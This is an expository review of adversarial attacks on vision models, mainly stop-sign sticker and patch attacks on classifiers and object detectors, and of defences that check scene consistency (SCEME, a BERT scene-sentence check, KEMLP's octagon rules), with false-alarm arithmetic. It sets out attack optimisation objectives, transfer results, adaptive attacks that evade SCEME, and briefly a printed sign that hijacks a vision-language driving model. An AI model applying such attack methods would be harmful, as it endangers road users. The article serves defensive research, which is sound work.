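# Semantic-consistency and knowledge-graph defences for vision systems, and the domain knowledge they need

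## Attacks on vision systems and the idea of checking whether a scene makes sense

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The standard illustration in computer vision is a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, filmed it from an approaching car, and ran video frames through a neural network that classifies road signs. The network classified 84.8% of those frames as "Speed Limit 45".

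A passenger in the same car would be unlikely to have made that mistake, because the sign still has eight sides. Stop signs also tend to stand at junctions, with a stop line and a zebra crossing painted on the road, where a 45 mph limit would be unusual. Semantic-consistency checks try to give a vision system this kind of common sense by testing whether its outputs agree in meaning with one another, with the scene, or with known facts. Facts about the subject of the images, such as "stop signs are octagonal", are domain knowledge. An object's context is the other objects, the background and the layout around it.

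The formal definition of an adversarial example also includes a human observer. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) compares a machine classifier $f_1$ with a human annotator $f_2$. An altered image $x^*$ is an adversarial example of the original $x$ if the classifier labels the two images differently ($f_1(x) \neq f_1(x^*)$), the annotator labels them the same ($f_2(x) = f_2(x^*)$), and the images lie within a set distance of each other in the features a person uses.

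Finding stickers that work is an optimisation problem. Eykholt and colleagues searched for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_p \;+\; \mathrm{NPS} \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M$ confines the change to chosen areas of the sign. The first term keeps the change small, and the second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The third is the network's loss $J$ for the attacker's target label $y^*$, averaged over images $x_i$ of the sign taken from many distances and angles and in different light. Without this averaging, the stickers might work from one spot on the road and fail a few metres further on. $T_i$ rotates and scales the stickers to match each image.

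The result is narrower than its fame suggests. The network could classify only 17 kinds of American sign, and the researchers cropped the sign out of every frame by hand before classifying it, whereas a car has to find the sign itself.

### From an image to labelled boxes

A classifier gives one label to a whole image. An object detector draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each one. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that probably contain an object, then label each region or dismiss it as background. Single-shot detectors do both in one pass. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains how one of these, YOLO v2, works. It lays a grid of 19 by 19 cells over the image and predicts five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in all. Each box has coordinates, a confidence that it contains an object,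 and a probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The program multiplies the confidence by the highest of those probabilities, drops the box if the product is too low, and then removes boxes that largely duplicate a higher-scoring one. A newer family of detectors, which includes DETR, uses transformers, the network design behind today's language models.

All this makes a detector harder to attack than a classifier. To hide a sign, the attacker has to lower the score of every box that might cover it, and those boxes change as the car moves. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), a reply to the sticker experiment, reported that the attack failed against standard detectors. In their 2018 paper, Eykholt and colleagues optimised new stickers to lower the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any cell. With these stickers, YOLO v2 missed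 the stop sign in 85% of video frames in the laboratory and 63.5% outdoors.

A detector also gives the defender more information, because it outputs a list of objects with their positions. A check can compare each object with the rest.

### What attackers want and what they know

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) introduces SCEME, an attack detector that learns context from images, and describes three goals of attacks on object detectors. A miscategorisation attack makes the object detector give an object the wrong label. A hiding attack makes it miss an object, either because its confidence falls too low or because it classifies the region as background. An appearing attack makes it detect an object where there is only background.

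A consistency check can compare a wrong label or an invented object with its surroundings, because either one appears in the vision system's output. A successful hiding attack leaves no label to check, so the only clue may be that an expected object is missing, as when there is a stop line with no stop sign near it.

The goals also differ in difficulty when the target is a whole car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found that commercial sign-recognition systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the system could detect the sign, while an appearing attack needs to work only once.

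Attacks also differ in where and how much they change the image. Someone who can edit the image file may change every pixel by an amount too small for people to see; researchers cap the change at $\epsilon$, often between 4 and 16 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, covers only one area, but the attacker can put any pattern there. Removing noise or rescaling the image helps against faint changes but much less against patches, according to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

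Digital attacks assume access to the image after the camera has taken it. A physical attacker can alter only objects in front of the lens and cannot change the background. The camera may also not register a faint pattern, and printers reproduce colours inaccurately. Most physical attacks are therefore visible, and the 2017 stickers imitated graffiti to avoid suspicion. Where a driving system relies on a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, the attacker may need only a sign whose words the model follows as an instruction. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes such an attack. Attackers can also tamper with the training data or the model itself, which *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) treats as separate attack surfaces. Semantic-consistency checks mainly address the third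 surface, the input.

Then there is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker has neither. The usual method is to build the attack on a substitute model and rely on attack transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example for one model to fool another. How well this works varies enormously. The poster that Eykholt and colleagues designed in 2018 against YOLO v2 also fooled Faster R-CNN, in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. Wang and colleagues tried published hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect at all, although the original papers had reported an average transfer success of 51.6%. Yet against certain functions of certain cars an attack worked every time.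 Transformer detectors show the same split between the two kinds of attacker: in *Corrupting Attention* (2026), attacks built on a substitute model left a DETR detector largely intact, while an earlier method that worked directly on the detector cut its average precision to 4.1 out of 100. (Average precision is the usual score for detectors. It combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right.)

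An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. An attacker with white-box access to the object detector has all its weights, but may not know that a second program compares the detector's labels with the scene. A defence that stops this attacker may fail against one who has read the paper describing it.

### Three ways to write down what belongs at a street corner

A program that checks whether a scene makes sense needs knowledge in a form it can use. A neural network can learn context from a large set of images and store it in its weights, or people can write the knowledge out explicitly.

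A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are relations between them. ConceptNet, a graph of general knowledge described by Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) in *ConceptNet 5.5*, joins everyday words and phrases with labelled edges and draws on experts, volunteers and online games. It holds more than 200,000 concepts and over 30 kinds of relation, according to *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024). WordNet is a narrower, dictionary-like database of English that groups synonyms and links the groups mainly by "is a kind of" relations. For the street scene, ConceptNet's *traffic light* entry has the edge "traffic light is a type of light" and a link to the matching WordNet entry. Its *corner of two streets* entry places a stop sign, a crosswalk and a traffic light at that location, which is the kind of information a check on the stickered sign needs.

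The same entry also lists a coffee shop, a choice of direction and a dead body as things found at a corner. Volunteers supplied these edges by saying what one might find there, so the edges don't show what one would never find. To conclude that a 45 mph sign is suspicious, a defence has to add other information, such as a count of how often two objects appear together in real images.

A scene graph describes a single image. Its nodes are the objects in that image and its edges are the relations between them, such as "stop sign beside crossing", "stop line in front of crossing" and "car behind stop line". The knowledge graph describes street corners in general, so a check can look for edges in the scene graph that fit badly with it. But vision models produce the scene graph, so an attack on those models can corrupt it too.

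If-then rules are the most compact form of domain knowledge. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) uses the rule "if it is a stop sign, then it is an octagon" in KEMLP, a pipeline for road signs. Using such a rule requires an auxiliary model that recognises the supporting fact (here, the shape) and a reasoning module that combines the models' outputs according to the rules.

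The direction of a rule determines which attacks it can catch. The rule "if it is a stop sign, then it is an octagon" can catch an attack that makes a rectangular speed limit sign come out as "stop", because the shape model finds a rectangle where the label requires an octagon. It can't catch the attack in which the stickered stop sign comes out as "Speed Limit 45", because it places no condition on speed limit signs. Catching that attack takes the converse, "if it is an octagon, then it is a stop sign", or a separate rule that speed limit signs are rectangular. Whoever writes the rules has to consider both directions for every class worth protecting.

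### Raising an alarm and correcting the label

A check that finds a conflict can either raise an alarm or correct the label. An alarm signals to the rest of the system that something is wrong with the image or an object in it, but leaves open what the object really is. Correction requires more specific knowledge because it has to single out one label. A zebra crossing makes "Speed Limit 45" doubtful, but it is equally compatible with a stop sign, a yield sign or a traffic light. An octagonal shape narrows the options to a stop sign.

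Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, built a pure alarm, and one that needs hardly any domain knowledge. Two models process the same street image: an object detector, and a segmentation model that traces the outline of each object. A box and an outline match if they overlap sufficiently and have the same label. With $C_{det}$ as the share of boxes that have a match and $C_{seg}$ as the share of outlines that have one, the consistency score of the image is

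$$C = \frac{2\,C_{det}\,C_{seg}}{C_{det}+C_{seg}}$$

and the system raises an alarm when $C$ falls below a threshold. For one of their detectors, a threshold of 0.75 would flag clean images, and one of 0.2 would let attacked images pass.

A lower alarm threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually report ROC-AUC, which covers all thresholds. It is the chance that the alarm scores a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random clean one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 30 of Chen and colleagues' model pairs scored above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The attacker was white-box, but each attack in the main experiment targeted one model of the pair and ignored the other, so these scores are little evidence of how the defence would perform against someone who tries to fool both in the same way.

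A detector with a high ROC-AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. A camera running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean 360 false alarms an hour, in a place where there may never be an attack.

The main measure for systems that correct labels is robust accuracy, the share of attacked inputs that the system labels correctly. It should be reported with clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs labelled correctly, because a defence can improve one and worsen the other. Robust accuracy measures performance only against the attacks tested. A stricter measure, certified accuracy, counts only correct labels that are guaranteed to stay the same under any change to the input below a stated size.

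### Why researchers turned to meaning

The main alternatives are adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training set, and patch removal, which blanks out suspicious areas before detection. In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, the best patch-removal method raised average precision on people wearing patches from about 31 to 77, though adaptive attacks got past many of the methods tested. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against adaptive attacks that use adversarial patterns covering a person's clothing. Against one such pattern, ten defences that did not rely on adversarial training scored 6 or less, while the paper's own adversarial training method scored 60.2 but did slightly worse on clean images. However, *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) reports that adversarial training alone did not sufficiently harden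 a YOLOv10 detector against patches that the researchers retrained in successive rounds.

Both approaches depend on what attacks look like, and a new kind of attack can look different. Gürel and colleagues criticise earlier defences in general because robustness to one type of attack typically does not carry over to others. A rule that stop signs are octagonal applies however the attacker produced the wrong label, for example with stickers, pixel changes or clothing, as long as the shape model still works. The attacker then has to change the label and keep the shape, the crossing and the stop line consistent with it. But the octagon rule protects only stop signs, and a system for another subject needs other facts and other models to recognise them.

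## Laboratory tests of context learned from images

A network can learn context from photographs without written rules. If trained on enough street scenes, for example, it can learn that stop signs occur near stop lines. Li and colleagues built SCEME on this idea in 2020 and described it as the first defence for object detectors to use scene context. The same laboratory followed with a second method in 2021. Both methods date from an earlier generation of object detectors, and later work has changed how their results should be interpreted.

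### How SCEME works

SCEME is built on Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions of an image and then labels them. For each region, Faster R-CNN computes a feature vector $r$, a list of numbers that summarises the region's appearance. SCEME builds a graph with one node for each region and one for the whole scene, and connects every node to all the others. The nodes pass messages along these connections, so the region with the stickered stop sign receives information about the stop line, the crossing and the whole street.

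A gated recurrent unit, a small network with a memory, merges each message into the region's features. In its standard form, a unit that holds features $r$ and receives a message $v$ computes

$$\gamma_r=\sigma(W_r v+U_r r),\qquad \gamma_u=\sigma(W_u v+U_u r)$$

$$r'=\gamma_u\odot r+(1-\gamma_u)\odot\tanh\big(Wv+U(\gamma_r\odot r)\big)$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ hold learned weights, $\sigma$ maps each entry to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The reset gate $\gamma_r$ controls how much of the old features goes into the new content, and the update gate $\gamma_u$ controls how much of the old vector is kept unchanged. SCEME has two such units, one that receives its message from the scene node and one that receives a weighted sum of the other regions, with weights that depend on their relative position, size and tendency to occur together. SCEME then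 averages the two updated vectors.

Li and colleagues trained this network to detect objects while keeping Faster R-CNN's weights fixed. During training they randomly blanked out parts of each region's features, which forced the network to rely more on the region's surroundings.

The gates show how the surroundings altered the description of a region, so SCEME stores them together with the region's features in a context profile:

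$$x=[\,r,\ \gamma_{u1},\ \gamma_{u2},\ \gamma_{r1},\ \gamma_{r2}\,]$$

The last component is a set of auto-encoders. An auto-encoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it, which works well only for inputs like those in its training data. SCEME has one for each class, trained on profiles from clean images, and one for background, to catch hiding attacks. It needs no examples of attacks. When Faster R-CNN gives a region the label $c$, SCEME runs the region's profile through that class's auto-encoder $A_c$ and raises an alarm if the reconstruction error $L(x, A_c(x))$ exceeds a threshold. If the stickered sign were labelled "Speed Limit 45", the speed-limit auto-encoder would rebuild its profile badly because the sign is at a junction.

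### What the 2020 tests found

Li and colleagues used two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes and an average of 2.3 objects per image, and MS COCO, which has 80 classes and an average of 7.7. The attacker knew Faster R-CNN's weights and training data but did not account for SCEME, and altered one object or one piece of background per image. For the "physical" attacks, the researchers pasted printable sticker patterns into the image file instead of printing them.

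The tests compared SCEME with Feature Squeezing, a defence that does not use context. Feature Squeezing reduces the number of colours, smooths the image, and raises an alarm if the model's output changes too much. The table gives ROC-AUC for both methods, and for a version of SCEME whose auto-encoders received only the region features $r$, without the gates.

| Attack | VOC: SCEME | VOC: features only | VOC: Feature Squeezing | COCO: SCEME | COCO: features only | COCO: Feature Squeezing |
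|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, wrong label | 0.938 | 0.866 | 0.724 | 0.959 | 0.901 | 0.681 |
| Digital, hiding | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.620 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0.682 |
| Digital, appearing | 0.869 | 0.828 | 0.597 | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.578 |
| Sticker, wrong label | 0.973 | 0.947 | 0.779 | 0.989 | 0.972 | 0.699 |
| Sticker, hiding | 0.976 | 0.964 | 0.661 | 0.968 | 0.954 | 0.687 |
| Sticker, appearing | 0.970 | 0.927 | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.540 |

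SCEME scored above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests. It did worst on digitally invented objects, especially those that overlapped no real object. On PASCAL VOC, it scored 0.748 when there was no overlap and 0.924 when the overlap was large. Its large margin over Feature Squeezing is less impressive than it looks, because Feature Squeezing was a method for classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt it to regions themselves.

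Context seems to account for only a small part of this success. Adding the gates to the region features raised ROC-AUC by less than 0.08 in every test. This comparison somewhat understates the role of context, because Faster R-CNN's deeper layers draw on a large part of the image, so the region features already contain some of the surroundings. But the results by number of objects also suggest that SCEME doesn't rely mainly on neighbouring objects, since it would then have done worst on images with only one. Against digital wrong-label attacks on COCO, it scored 0.976 on images with a single object, 0.891 with four objects and 0.965 with six.

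Even an object alone in an image has an appearance and a background, and Faster R-CNN usually proposes several overlapping regions for it, whose labels should agree. This agreement seems to matter a good deal, since SCEME's score against digital wrong-label attacks on PASCAL VOC rose from 0.830 for objects with one to three proposed regions to 0.950 for those with nine to twelve. A simple graph of which objects occur together scored only 0.605 on COCO against digital wrong labels and 0.546 against stickers. So SCEME relies only partly on other objects in the scene, such as a zebra crossing that makes a speed limit sign unlikely.

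The surroundings mattered more when the researchers allowed very few false alarms. In a separate test on 1,000 altered stop signs, with a threshold that flagged 0.1% of clean regions, SCEME caught 54%, the features-only version 33% and Feature Squeezing none. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SCEME caught 89% and the features-only version 83%.

This stop-sign test is easier than the example that motivated it, however, because none of the wrong labels tested is another road sign, which would be much harder to rule out at a junction than a giraffe. COCO has no class for speed limit signs. It also has too few examples of many classes to train an auto-encoder, so Li and colleagues trained auto-encoders for only 11 of the 80 classes, plus background, and tested only wrong labels from that list. Apart from the stop sign, the list consists of car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant,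 cow and cat.

The need for many examples of every class also limits reuse. Someone could apply SCEME to factory parts without writing any rules, but they would need enough clean images of each part in its normal surroundings. They would also have to use Faster R-CNN as the detector, because SCEME relies on its internal features.

### A scene written as a sentence

*Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) removed the dependence on one detector by using only the list of detected objects. The method divides the image into a three-by-three grid and turns each object into a "word" made of its label and its cell, such as "bus, cell 4". The words are sorted by cell to form a sentence that describes the scene. With nine cells, the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC give a vocabulary of 180 words, and COCO's 80 classes give 720.

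A language model then learns which words go together. The researchers used a version of BERT, a model that trains by predicting hidden words from the rest of a sentence, and trained it on the labels that people had given the photographs. It never processes a pixel. To check a new image, the method hides each word in turn and records the probability that the model assigns to the word that was actually there. The lowest of these is the consistency score of the image:

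$$C=\min_i\ p(w_i \mid \text{all other words})$$

If the object detector reports a bus, a traffic light and a giraffe, the giraffe should lower the score to almost zero. The method raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

The model needs only labels and positions, so the same trained model works with different object detectors. Yin and colleagues tested it with Faster R-CNN and YOLO. Against wrong labels and invented objects, it scored between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the dataset and detector. It did worse against all three kinds of attack when it ignored the grid cells, so even a coarse position is useful.

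Scores were lower for hiding attacks, at 0.74 on PASCAL VOC and 0.55, close to guessing, on COCO. COCO images contain many objects, and a group of five people still looks ordinary with one missing. Feature Squeezing did better in three of the four hiding comparisons. SCEME, which the researchers rescored so that each image received the error of its most suspicious region, reached 0.95 against hiding attacks on PASCAL VOC. SCEME can still use the hidden object's pixels, whereas the sentence omits the object entirely.

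Scenes with few objects are a problem in principle for the sentence method, because a one-word sentence has no context. Yin and colleagues left single-object images out of their experiments and did not break down the results by number of objects, so the effect of having only one or two neighbours is unclear. The method did slightly better on PASCAL VOC than on COCO, although PASCAL VOC has fewer objects per image, which does not suggest a steep decline. But PASCAL VOC also has far fewer classes, which makes prediction easier. The sentence method cannot help with a lone stop sign on a country road, while SCEME can at least use the background.

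The defence also misses attacks whose result fits the scene. In one example, the attack changed a person's label to "horse", but a scene with a person and a horse is normal. In another, it changed the label of a keyboard next to a laptop to "laptop". Yin and colleagues argue that such attacks do less harm, since a car that mistakes a bus for another car will still try to avoid it. That is reasonable when the wrong label is similar to the right one, but it does not cover hiding attacks, which can remove a pedestrian from a detected group without making the scene odd.

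An attacker can also deliberately aim for a consistent scene. An attack from the same laboratory, described in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021), got past SCEME's check in over 80% of attempts in most settings. The high scores from 2020 therefore apply only to attackers who do not know about the check or do not try to evade it. Some later attack detectors, such as the one in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), use a general vision-language model instead of a purpose-built context model.

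### Checks that need no facts about the world

*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) detects patches that hide people from an object detector by checking whether the detector's own results are consistent. The check runs the detector on small regions of the image, enlarges them step by step, and compares the results with those for the whole image. It raises an alarm if the detector finds a person in a region but misses that person in the whole image. It needs no information about where people usually stand or what they stand next to. It targets hiding attacks, the kind that defeated the sentence method on COCO.

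A similar defence, by Chen and colleagues in 2026, compares an object detector with a segmentation model to detect attacks. It processed 20 frames a second. It worked best when the two models had similar designs, even though an attack on one could then also damage the other. An attack on one Faster R-CNN model cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and, by transfer, cut that of a similar segmentation model from 19.8 to 1.5. But the detector produced many more false riders and motorcycles than the segmentation model, and these mismatches revealed the attack. Weaker attacks, which changed the pixels less, were harder to detect.

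Self-consistency checks are easier to reuse than SCEME because they don't rely on assumptions about particular settings, such as streets or kitchens. A factory could in principle run the same comparison on its own object detector, although the published tests cover only people and road traffic. The checks can't detect an image that makes no sense if the system reads it correctly. If a vandal replaces the stop sign at a junction with a genuine speed limit sign, every view and every model will produce the same reading, "Speed Limit 45". Detecting the swap would require knowledge about junctions.

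### What a high score means when attacks are rare

Even with a ROC-AUC above 0.95, the share of alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are.

Suppose that an attacker has altered 1 frame in 10,000, and that a check catches 95% of attacked frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. Out of a million frames, which is about 28 hours of driving at ten frames a second, 100 are attacked and 999,900 are clean. The check correctly flags 95 frames and wrongly flags 49,995. The share of alarms that are real is

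$$\frac{95}{95+49{,}995}\approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. A driver or a control system that responded to every alarm would respond to roughly 500 false ones for each attack.

These assumed rates are better than the headline result. If the suspicion scores of clean and attacked frames follow bell curves of the same width, catching 95% of attacked frames at a 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.99. With a ROC-AUC of 0.95, the check would catch only about 75% at the same false-alarm rate. An attack rate of 1 in 10,000 is also probably a high estimate for an ordinary car.

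A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but most alarms would still be false. If SCEME's stop-sign results applied to whole frames, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with 54% detection would give 54 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million frames, so about 5% of alarms would be real. For half of them to be real at 95% detection, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one clean frame in 10,500. None of the tests described here shows a rate that low, and a test with a few thousand clean images couldn't establish one.

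SCEME's figures are also per region, and Faster R-CNN proposes hundreds of regions per image. With 100 regions in a frame and independent errors, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per region would flag nearly 10% of clean frames. Errors on overlapping regions tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 0.1%.

Requiring an alarm to persist over several frames would remove random errors but not those caused by an unusual scene, which stays unusual for as long as the camera films it.

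### True but unusual scenes

The sentence method of Yin and colleagues raised one of its false alarms on an unaltered photograph of a boat and a cow, which had rarely or never appeared together in its training data. The alarm correctly flagged the boat as out of place, but a context check measures how unusual a scene is, and a scene can be unusual without an attack.

Researchers often quantify this with normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

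$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

The co-occurrence score is 1 if two classes always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never occur together. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) computes it for all pairs of COCO classes from 117,266 training images. Toasters and microwaves are a typical pair, toasters and cars are an atypical one, and toasters and giraffes never appear in the same image. A model that has learned only from such data may be unable to tell a pair that is rare in the world from one that is impossible.

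A second problem is that object detectors make more mistakes in unusual scenes. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) rated how well each object in unaltered COCO photographs suited the type of scene, then divided the objects into five equal groups by this rating. Five detectors, including recent transformer models, missed between 29% and 66% more objects in the least compatible group than in the middle one. They also missed 8% to 23% more in the most compatible group, so a typical setting does not guarantee accuracy. A context check that relies on the detector's output therefore has its least reliable input in the scenes that already look suspicious.

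Gairola and colleagues tested five families of current models, from specialised detectors to large multimodal language models, and all of them scored lower when an object appeared with others it does not usually appear with. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for the best specialised detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to text. Larger models had a smaller gap but still had one, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

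Newer models that judge context also raise many false alarms. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, used an image generator to replace one object in each of 97,722 COCO photographs, mostly with something that did not belong there. They then trained three small vision-language models to judge, respectively, whether an object's location, size and co-occurrence with other objects made sense. On 2,000 original photographs, in which they counted every object as in context, the location model wrongly flagged 8.6%, the co-occurrence model 13% and the size model 16.8%. The paper defines an object as out of context if it fails any of the three criteria, so the combined false-alarm rate would be at least 16.8%. In the base-rate example, a rate of 16.8% would mean about 168,000 false alarms in 28 hours.

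The obvious remedy is to train on more unusual scenes. Gairola and colleagues pasted objects into training images next to atypical partners, which reduced the gap by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and up to 23 points on artificial ones, without lowering overall accuracy. This clearly helps an object detector, which should recognise a boat wherever it is. Yin and colleagues suggest that extending the training set of a context check could reduce false alarms, but a check that has learned to accept a boat beside a cow will also accept a fake boat that an attacker has created there.

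## Laboratory tests of written rules and knowledge graphs

A context check learned from photographs flags a boat beside a cow because the pair is rare. A written rule such as "stop signs are octagonal" does not depend on how common a scene is, so it does not flag a real stop sign in a cow pasture. But someone has to supply the rule, and a second model has to recognise octagons reliably enough to override the first. KEMLP, the road-sign pipeline from 2021, uses rules that its designers wrote by hand. Other researchers have extracted rules from annotated photographs or taken them from ConceptNet.

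### How KEMLP combines its models

KEMLP combines a main model, which is an ordinary neural network that classifies the whole sign, with auxiliary models that each make a narrower prediction, such as whether the border is an octagon. Two kinds of rule connect these predictions to the labels. In a permissive rule, the evidence is sufficient for the label, as in "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign". In a preventive rule, the label requires the evidence, as in "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon".

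For one label, let $o$ be 1 if the final answer is "stop" and 0 if it is "not a stop sign". The main model's answer is $s_*$, the permissive models' answers are $s_i$, and the preventive models' answers are $s_j$. Gürel and colleagues define the probability of each final answer as

$$P(o)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(b_o+w_*\,\mathbb 1[o=s_*]+\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb 1[s_i\Rightarrow o]+\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb 1[o\Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

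The symbol $\mathbb 1[\dots]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Each possible answer therefore gets the weight $w_*$ if it agrees with the main model, plus the weight of every rule it satisfies. The bias $b_o$ can favour one answer from the start.

Suppose that an attack on a rectangular speed limit sign makes the main model say "stop". The main model has weight 1, the octagon detector behind the preventive rule has weight 2 and finds no octagon, and the bias is zero. The answer "stop" agrees with the main model but breaks the rule, so its total is 1. The answer "not a stop sign" contradicts the main model but satisfies the rule, so its total is 2. The result is

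$$P(\text{not a stop sign})=\frac{e^2}{e^1+e^2}\approx 0.73$$

and KEMLP overrules the main model.

A preventive rule can only count against a label. If the detector had found an octagon, both answers would have satisfied the rule, so its weight would have cancelled out and the main model's output alone would have determined the label.

Recognising the stickered stop sign requires the permissive rule. The main model outputs "not a stop sign" with weight 1, and the octagon detector gives a positive result with weight 2. "Stop" scores 2, while "not a stop sign" scores 1 because it would mean the octagon isn't a stop sign. The probability of "stop" is again 0.73.

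The two kinds of rule also need different detectors. A permissive rule needs one that rarely reports an octagon that isn't there, since a false report can make the system identify a stop sign where there is none. The detector for a preventive rule must rarely miss a real octagon, since a miss can make the system reject a real stop sign. Gürel and colleagues trained separate networks, penalising false reports more heavily in one and misses more heavily in the other.

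KEMLP learns its weights from data. The main model is almost always right on clean images, so fitting the weights to those images alone would give it nearly all the weight. To prevent this, the researchers flipped the main model's answer at random in a fraction of the training samples. This fraction is in effect a guess about how common attacks will be. The researchers tried eleven values between 0 and 1 and reported the best one for each type of test, such as 0.4 for stickers and 0.8 for the main pixel attacks. Anyone deploying the system would have to choose one value in advance, but the paper also reports consistent gains with a fixed value of 0.5.

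### Twelve signs, 24 rules, 19 models

Gürel and colleagues used 12 of the 43 sign types in the German road-sign dataset, because rules and detectors for all 43 would have taken too much engineering. Each of the 12 has one permissive and one preventive rule. Six signs, including stop and yield, have a border that no other sign in the set shares, so the border alone can identify them. The other six share their borders, so their permissive rules use what is inside the border: the digits 20, 50 or 120, one of two arrows, or the blank circle that means "no vehicles".

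This took 19 models: the main model, 14 that detect borders, three that detect an arrow or a blank circle, and one that reads digits.

The auxiliary models receive processed versions of the main model's image. A conventional segmentation program, GrabCut, first separates the sign from its background. The pipeline then deletes everything except the border for the border detectors, and uses an edge filter to reduce the inside of the sign to outlines for the content detectors. Neither GrabCut nor the edge filter uses a neural network, and in the paper's examples both still work on images that fool the main model.

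KEMLP's robustness could therefore come from the rules or from this preprocessing, which removes much of the attack before the detectors run. No experiment separates the two, for instance by feeding the same auxiliary outputs to a classifier without rules.

### KEMLP's results on road signs

For the "physical" test, the researchers digitally pasted the stickers designed by Eykholt and colleagues onto 40 images of stop signs. The main model labelled two of these images correctly (5%), and KEMLP labelled 35 correctly (87.5%). Without the stickers, both labelled all 40 correctly.

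DOA, a defence without rules, did about as well. It is a form of adversarial training that adds adversarial rectangles to the training images. Its better version reached 90% on attacked images and 95% on clean ones. When the DOA-trained network replaced KEMLP's main model, the pipeline classified all 40 attacked images correctly.

The pixel attacks used the full test set of 3,888 images, and the attacker computed each change against the main model alone. The table gives the percentage of images that KEMLP labelled correctly with an ordinary main model and with one adversarially trained on changes of up to 8 brightness steps.

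| Largest change per pixel (of 255) | Ordinary model | Same, with KEMLP | Adversarially trained model | Same, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 99.38 | 98.28 | 93.72 | 96.79 |
| 4 | 67.31 | 85.39 | 84.21 | 92.08 |
| 8 | 43.13 | 71.76 | 71.76 | 81.58 |
| 16 | 13.50 | 48.89 | 43.16 | 59.18 |
| 32 | 3.63 | 26.13 | 13.01 | 30.61 |

At a perturbation size of 8, KEMLP and adversarial training each reach 71.76% robust accuracy, but KEMLP lowers clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.7 for adversarial training. Combining them works better than using either alone, and adding KEMLP recovers about half of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training. At a perturbation size of 32, however, about 70% of labels are wrong even with both.

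The main argument for rules was that they should work against attacks the designer did not foresee, and KEMLP did well against such attacks. Gürel and colleagues tested artificial fog, snow, JPEG artefacts, striped patterns and elastic distortions, each optimised to fool the main model and each at two strengths. The ordinary model labelled between 24% and 60% of these images correctly, and KEMLP between 52% and 80%. DOA, which had done very well against stickers, was only 11.3% accurate under the stronger JPEG attack, and adding the rules raised its accuracy to 61.8%. KEMLP also helped when there was no attacker. It raised accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with reduced contrast, but by only two percentage points on images with simulated fog that was not optimised to fool the model.

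The rules can also lower performance when the main model is more robust than the auxiliary models. In a test with attacks of size 32 built on a substitute model, a network with strong adversarial training scored 73.2% alone and 70.5% inside KEMLP.

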